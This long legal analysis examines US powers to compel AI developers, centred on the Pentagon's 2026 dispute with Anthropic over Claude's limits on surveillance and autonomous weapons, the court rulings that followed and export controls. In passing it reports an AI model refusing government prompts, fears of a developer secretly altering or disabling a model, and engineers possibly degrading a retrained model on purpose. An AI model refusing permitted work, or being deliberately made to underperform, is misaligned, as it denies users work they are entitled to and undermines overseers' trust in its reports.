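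The COVID-19 pandemic brought the compulsory powers back into public view. In March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to require General Motors, which had never sold ventilators, to accept contracts for them. This is probably the best modern precedent for making a company supply something new, but it is a weak one, because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist firm and signed a $489 million contract within two weeks. No court had to decide whether the order was lawful. In April, FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used the allocation power to hold back exports of masks and gloves.

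President Biden's 2023 reporting order, which relied on Title VII, applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It required companies to report who held the weights and how they were protected, but not to hand over the weights. Companies were due to start reporting in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Commerce later proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never completed it, and Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

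Hegseth's threat to Anthropic on 24 February 2026 went much further. Officials told the company that they might invoke the Act to use its software "even if the company didn't agree", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Accounts differ on what the Pentagon would have ordered. Rozenshtein thought it would most likely have demanded the same model without the contractual restrictions. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe a threat to make the company redesign its product's safety architecture, which would be far more intrusive. The deadline passed on 27 February without a reported order. Instead, the administration moved to exclude Anthropic from government work.

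The Trump administration has invoked the Act several times since, but presidents often invoke it for purposes other than compulsion. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum about limited munitions capacity and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Roque's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was interested in voluntary agreements that let companies work together on supply problems. The petrol and diesel plan announced on 22 October was to spend $150 million on increasing production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

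### Serving the government first

Suppose a developer sells access to a model through its own cloud, and its usage policy forbids surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon places a rated order for a large block of computing time on the developer's standard terms. The government has a very strong case, because the developer already sells this service and the statute plainly gives military orders priority.

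The developer can object only to the timing. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It can't reject a date because of ordinary customers' bookings, but it may be able to because of earlier rated orders. Rated orders are graded DO or DX, and DX orders take precedence. Computing capacity is scarce, so a large enough order could noticeably slow the service for everyone else.

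Under a priority order, the Pentagon would still be buying on standard terms, and the ban on surveillance would remain in the contract. The order therefore doesn't weaken limits on what the model may be used for unless the government also rewrites the terms.

### Selling the same model without the usage policy

Suppose the Pentagon orders the same model without the ban. The government would say it is asking for nothing new, since the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract terms change. It could place a rated order and have Commerce override the developer's right to insist on its usual terms. Or it could use the allocation power and impose an "any lawful use" clause as one of the president's conditions.

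The developer would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. This argument is more convincing when the developer runs the model itself, watches for misuse and closes accounts, because the restrictions then shape what the customer gets. It was weaker for Anthropic, whose model ran on the Pentagon's own classified systems, where the company couldn't see how it was used. In that arrangement the restrictions are only a promise, and the model without them looks like the same product.

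The word "conditions" is also ambiguous. In an ordinary allocation, the government attaches conditions to what the recipient gets, as when a factory receives copper only for making shells. A developer could argue that the power to set such conditions doesn't include removing the seller's conditions for the recipient's benefit. The government would answer that the text contains no such distinction. Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government. Rozenshtein's view seems right on the text alone, but it leaves out Commerce's rules on allocation, under which the Pentagon would have to explain why it couldn't meet its needs through rated orders when rival developers had agreed to its terms.

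The developer's broadest argument is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it gave the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, holding that a statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not let him tax them. A developer would say that the Act's phrase "upon such conditions" is just as weak a basis for letting the president rewrite any company's terms of sale, and that no president had claimed this power in the Act's 76 years.

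The major questions doctrine would probably work better as a reason to read the Defense Production Act narrowly than as a complete defence. Only three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case relied on it, and the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security. The tariff statute did not mention tariffs, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies to accept contracts. The Pentagon could also describe its order as a dispute over one contract rather than a new power over the economy.

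If the Pentagon won, the order would remove the developer's contractual objection to surveillance, but the model might still refuse the work because of its training.

### Retraining the model to remove its safeguards

The Pentagon might therefore order the developer to train those refusals out. Rozenshtein explains that its best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Government lawyers could cite the ventilators and Agent Orange, which was made to military specifications.

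The developer would say that a retrained model is a new product. The regulation lets a company refuse to supply a new product unless Commerce directs otherwise, and Baker argues that a power to compel new products "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The developer's argument from the major questions doctrine is also stronger here, because the power to redesign a company's product goes well beyond the power to buy it. The New York ruling in Apple's favour offers only limited support, because it involved a much vaguer statute and a phone that Apple could get into without writing new software.

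The developer's existing products and services are the weak point in its case. Many AI companies offer fine-tuning, which is further training to suit a customer's needs. A company that does this for banks can't easily claim that it doesn't offer retraining. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov for national security customers. A developer may already have a version without safeguards that it prepared for CAISI's tests. The Pentagon could then order that version instead of requiring retraining. The developer would argue that it keeps the version for its own use and has never filled an order for it. Nobody has decided whether lending a model to a government testing body counts as filling an order, but a developer could state in the testing agreement that it doesn't.

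A retraining order might also count as compelled speech. The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression. A developer might argue that its model is also its own expression, because its staff decide what the model should value and how it should answer. On that view, an order to make the model help with mass surveillance would force them to write something they find abhorrent. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support, because the Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression.

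However, several justices in *Moody* doubted how far this reasoning extends to algorithms. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output is speech. The government would also argue that it wants a working tool for its own staff, so the public wouldn't hear the model's answers and take them for the company's opinions. The developer's claim is plausible but unsettled, and it is much weaker against an order that only changes contract terms, because the developer wouldn't have to create anything.

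Even if the order were lawful, the government would need a small group of specialists to carry it out, and it can't use the Act to stop them resigning. Officials would also struggle to prove that engineers had deliberately made a retrained model perform badly.

If the Pentagon issued such an order, Bullock expects the developer would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can be granted within days. That speed is important if the order demands retraining or the model's weights, because the developer can't undo its compliance once the Pentagon has a copy of the altered model.

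### Handing over test results or weights

The government could compel test results more easily. Biden's order required them under Title VII, and a future president could restore that requirement without new legislation. The developer could object that the power exists to help the government administer the Act, not to help an intelligence service find ways into foreign networks. This would be a good objection to a subpoena that openly stated that purpose.

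It would be a poor answer to a Commerce survey of AI companies' readiness to support national defence, since such a survey might reasonably ask how their models' safeguards fail. Commerce would then receive the hacking write-up as confidential business information, and could pass it to the intelligence service if the president determined that the national defence required doing so. An agency might not need the Act if CAISI already had a copy, and under Title VII officials are supposed to look for existing government data first.

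The government would find it harder to obtain a model's weights under the Act. Biden's order required only information about their ownership and security, and the power to inspect records and property does not clearly include the power to copy the weights and run them. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A developer could argue that an order to surrender weights would use interpretation to revive a power Congress had dropped. It would also have a claim for compensation, because the weights are probably its most valuable trade secret.

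The government would prefer to describe the weights as a product and place a rated order for a copy at a fair price. If the developer has only ever offered its model through its own cloud, the order would probably fail under the regulation, because the company keeps the weights for its own use. Commerce could override that ground for refusal, and the dispute would then return to the statute. But a developer that has sold copies in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold or the same share of its production, whichever is greater. Whether installing a model on a customer's classified computers counts as selling a copy would depend on the contract and on who controls the files.

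If the government wanted to seize something, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the military draft law, might serve it better than the Defense Production Act. Section 18 lets the president order articles for the armed forces and take over the plant of a manufacturer that refuses. But it dates from 1948, and courts would have to decide whether a file of model weights is an "article" and a data centre is a "plant".

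### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed in October 2025, and a November law revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension is a single sentence in a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. The president signed that bill the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

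If the Act lapses again, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing contracts. Existing rated contracts would continue, and agencies could arguably still place new orders under some of them, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An AI developer that had already signed a rated contract might therefore get little relief. The protection for companies that obey orders does not expire, and the information power, as worded, remains available to the president for two years after the Act ends.

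These deadlines make the Act politically risky to use against an American company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that, after the threat to Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

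A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill. The House Rules Committee (2026) has published similar wording as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill.

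The change would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because a disagreement over contract terms isn't an emergency in any ordinary sense. But the president declares national emergencies himself, and dozens are already in effect, some decades old. A determined administration could probably find one that covered military AI, or declare a new one.

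## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its limits?

Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon barred Claude from its systems and from work that contractors do for it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the broader statute. That exclusion is still in force, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling.

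### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

For about two years, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without treating it as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

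The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. From December to early March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract wording with Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator.

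Amodei based his case largely on what Claude could and couldn't do. He thought it wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records for a whole city, but until recently it would have had too few analysts to trace every resident's movements. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

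Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction of 9 January 2026 left little room for compromise. The argument was also becoming public. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Reporters covered the negotiations using unnamed sources, and Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the coverage.

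Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. No court has settled how far that act reaches in such a case.

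Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The President's order and the exclusion

President Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition.

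A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would bar a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. The Treasury followed on Monday. State Department staff wrote to one another about cancelling everything "ASAP".

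Michael wrote the formal justification on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcements. His four-page memorandum described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

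The measures also hurt Anthropic's business well outside the military contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask how the measures would affect them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

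### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Lawfare. Congress wanted to let the Pentagon reject equipment that might contain hidden flaws, such as a router that secretly copies messages to a foreign government. The San Francisco judge wrote in her March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

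Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency head exclude a supplier of information technology. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes it as rarely used. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the section's definition of risk, which resembles the older one except for a few important words.

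| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" its operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
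| Technology covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding troops | A wider class of information-technology products |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | The agency must give notice and hear a reply first, unless the need is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

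An ordinary product can illustrate the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate". If a company openly programmed its drones not to fly over airports, an army that needed to inspect a captured runway would be infuriated, but few people would call the company an adversary or say that it had subverted the drone. It would be more natural to say that the company manipulates how the drone operates, if "manipulate" just means "control".

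Both statutes require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under section 3252, the official must also tell Congress which alternatives were considered and why they wouldn't work. Section 4713 lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Neither statute authorizes the ban Hegseth had announced, which would forbid Pentagon contractors to trade with the supplier even on unrelated business.

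### The government's case for exclusion

Hegseth objected above all to giving a private company a veto. American law already restricts what the military may do, and the officials who apply it answer to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's executives do not. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, officers planning an operation would have to check the terms of every company whose software they relied on, and two suppliers might define "autonomous" differently. Michael expressed this worry when he complained that officers would have to telephone Anthropic for an exception.

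The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't count on Claude to work when needed. Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain requests, and in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A similar refusal during combat could cost lives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three appeals judges shared this concern at a hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work the way the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

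The Anthropic executive's remark about Claude's use in a military operation had added to the Pentagon's doubts. News reports in the court record linked such questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

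The government said cancelling its own agreement wouldn't have been enough, because contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the military. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that refuses two uses now might refuse a third later, perhaps after the military has come to depend on its model.

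Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief on the government's side, made a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a supplier creates serious uncertainty if the military depends on its technology and the supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

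### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another company. Axios reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, called buying elsewhere the obvious less intrusive measure, which the law required officials to consider first. She argued that the designation amounted to a permanent ban, labelled Anthropic a threat to national security, and could lead other agencies and private customers to drop the company.

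The company also denied that it could interfere with an operation, since it has no access to Claude on Pentagon systems. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon tests and approves it. The public-health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem after hearing about it.

The government's behaviour supported Anthropic on this point. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling Anthropic hostile. Hegseth had talked of forcing the company to supply the model, which makes little sense if he feared sabotage. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

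The Pentagon had good reasons to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, but its evidence that Anthropic might tamper with a model was weak. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its worry about unpredictable behaviour applies equally to Claude's replacements. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. A supplier that objects to some uses does have more motive to interfere than one that accepts them all, but officials had found no sign that Anthropic planned to.

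### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation and section 3252

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says on public matters, even if they could have taken the same step for another reason. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

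The government argued that refusing to accept a contract term isn't speech. Lin replied that Amodei had also explained publicly why the government shouldn't use AI in certain ways, and that people can speak about a matter of public concern while negotiating a contract. She relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

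Lin thought the Pentagon would not have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. The limits had been in place for two years, the private emails were polite, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She also cited a statement the government filed during the case, which said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, she reasoned, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by signing.

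The timing is less conclusive than Lin suggests. The measures came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that statement was also Anthropic's refusal, so the dates alone can't show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the government. The officials' posts and Michael's memorandum are better evidence because they criticise the publicity.

Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's, because the government has to manage its own work. Lin held that this rule didn't apply because Hegseth had tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic even on business unrelated to the military. She added that the government would lose under the more lenient rule too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to give a yes or no answer when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the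 President would violate the First Amendment.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by penalizing it without first giving it fair notice and a chance to respond. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the Pentagon must normally notify a company before listing it. The main fear in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. Given notice, the company could have corrected that mistake with a short technical explanation.

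Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert attacks by adversaries, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term. She wrote that the government's reading would let it apply the label to any supplier it found too arrogant or difficult. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no gentler measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

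The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin set aside that order and the section 3252 designation, and held that most of the agencies that had stopped using Claude on Trump's instructions had acted unlawfully. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers. The judgment doesn't require any agency to buy Claude, and the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

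### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713

Anthropic did worse in court in Washington from the start. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

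The final decision came on 25 September. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, Anthropic's conduct fits the definition, because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and a refusal can deny military users a function they want.

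Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at people with hostile intentions. The majority said it had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were "noble", but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why. It was not persuaded by the evidence that Anthropic has no back door, because the company shapes each new version through training. The judges wrote that the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use systems "trapped in amber". To get improved models, the military has to keep accepting new versions from the same supplier.

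The majority also accepted that no milder measure would be enough. Hegseth could have examined each contractor's use of Claude and banned only the risky uses, but the judges thought he could reasonably choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense. This reading is generous to the government, given that Congress wrote the requirement to restrain officials and almost any exclusion is quicker and simpler than a tailored alternative.

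Anthropic's complaint about notice also failed. The Pentagon, citing urgency, had told the company about the exclusion only after making it. But it sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply, and refused on 3 June to reverse the exclusion. The majority held that the need to move quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards. The judges added that even if the Pentagon had broken the statute's rule on advance notice, the error had not harmed Anthropic, because the company had since made its arguments and lost.

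The D.C. Circuit agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety. But the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI.

Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" in the statute takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She also cited the law's history, which showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". In her view, the statute doesn't apply to a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

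Two of Congress's wording choices favour the majority. It wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older statute said "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But if "manipulate" means no more than "control", every software company manipulates its products, because it decides what they will and won't do. A company that limits the number of rows in its spreadsheets would fit the definition. The only real check would then be the official's finding that exclusion is necessary, and the majority gave that finding considerable deference. Henderson's reading avoids this result, which is a good reason to prefer it.

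CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers during negotiations. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority in Washington wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition. Lin couldn't lift the section 4713 exclusion because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under that section. The appeals court's decision doesn't restore the section 3252 designation, the President's order or the ban on contractors' private dealings.

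As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but has no such power over civilian agencies. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after Lin's March order, the administration removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. An aircraft maker could probably still use Claude to answer airline passengers' questions, but not to write software for a fighter jet.

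Some companies may prefer not to test that boundary. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with a large military business and a cheap alternative to Claude might well decide that separating its projects isn't worth the trouble.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin considered the social media posts, the ban on private dealings and the designation together, while the appeals court considered only one exclusion from military procurement. A court could consistently find that the wider campaign was retaliation and that the narrower exclusion was an ordinary business decision. But both courts drew on Michael's memorandum, which Lin read as a complaint about bad publicity and the appeals court majority read as a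 complaint about a contract term.

The government's arguments in the two cases are also in tension. In San Francisco, it said it feared secret changes to the model, whatever the contract allowed. In Washington, it won on the ground that Anthropic had refused a contract term. These statements could both be true if the refusal made the government distrust Anthropic, but that doesn't explain why Michael was still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation.

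### What the rulings mean for other developers

Under Lin's ruling, a developer may refuse a contract term and explain its reasons in public. The government may respond by buying elsewhere, but not by trying to ruin the developer's other business. This protection depends on proof of motive, and Trump and Hegseth had made theirs unusually easy to prove. A more discreet official could write a memorandum about reliability and say nothing to the press, which would leave a court with much less evidence of motive.

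The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives that official a suitable legal tool. The Pentagon can exclude a developer under section 4713, without showing bad intent, if the developer refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential and can influence what its model will do. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. When Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, it likewise argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

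Under the ruling, the technical measures that make a limit effective also make it easier for the government to call the supplier a risk. OpenAI, for example, relies partly on its own filters to stop forbidden uses. A filter that blocks a request denies the user a function even more plainly than Claude's training does, so if the Pentagon ever objected to OpenAI's filters, it could cite the majority's reasoning almost word for word.

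The definition fits a condition on a safety finding poorly, even on the majority's reading, because a developer that hands over its hacking write-up "for defensive use only" isn't controlling how any product works. An official could still exclude the developer's models, and could use that threat to get the write-up without the condition.

Exclusion doesn't force a developer to drop its limits. Neither ruling requires Anthropic to supply Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The company has kept its restrictions on Claude but lost its military business, and the Pentagon has since signed agreements with suppliers that accepted broader terms.

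### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In such a rehearing, known as en banc, all the court's active judges hear the case instead of a panel of three. The D.C. Circuit seldom agrees to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the exclusion would normally stay in force in the meantime.

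In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's March order on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's August judgment has largely overtaken that appeal, because a final judgment normally replaces a temporary order. The government generally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, and it isn't clear from the public record whether it has done so. If it has, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide whether Michael's memorandum shows retaliation. It can consider the D.C. Circuit's contrary reading but doesn't have to follow it.

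## Can export controls and release approvals be used as pressure?

Yes. The Commerce Department can send a single company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreigner uses its model. The threat of losing foreign customers gives a developer a strong reason to do what the government wants. In June 2026, such a letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models for everyone. There is no public evidence that officials used the letter to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. They had a security reason for sending it, though the seriousness of the security concern is disputed. But a senior Pentagon official has since said that the administration will use export controls on AI companies that don't cooperate.

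### Pressure through other customers

Suppose a developer earns half its revenue abroad and won't let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance. The Commerce Department then sends it a letter requiring a licence for all foreign customers, citing a weakness in the model's safeguards. The letter doesn't mention surveillance or require the developer to supply the Pentagon. But the developer knows that it can't serve its foreign customers until officials are satisfied, and that the same administration wants it to drop its surveillance ban. If it offers to do so, the change will be voluntary, and there will be no order about surveillance for a court to review.

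A supply-chain-risk designation mainly affects customers who do business with the government, but export controls also affect customers who don't, such as a bank in Frankfurt that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon reviews applications for export licences, along with the State and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). If export controls halted a developer's foreign sales during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, the Pentagon would be one of the departments reviewing its application to resume them.

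### How export controls apply to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent US resident.

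Commerce normally introduces controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce doesn't publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

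Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls fit model weights best, because weights are the technology itself. A developer that copies its weights to a server in Dubai has plainly exported them. But a customer in Dubai who types questions into the developer's website never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

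The case for controlling access is weaker still when the foreign user is inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could answer that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them, so there seems to be little reason for the possibility of distillation to count for more.

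Commerce can also point to the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify barring foreigners from the whole model only if the developer's filters couldn't be relied on to block them.

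### Why a court may not help

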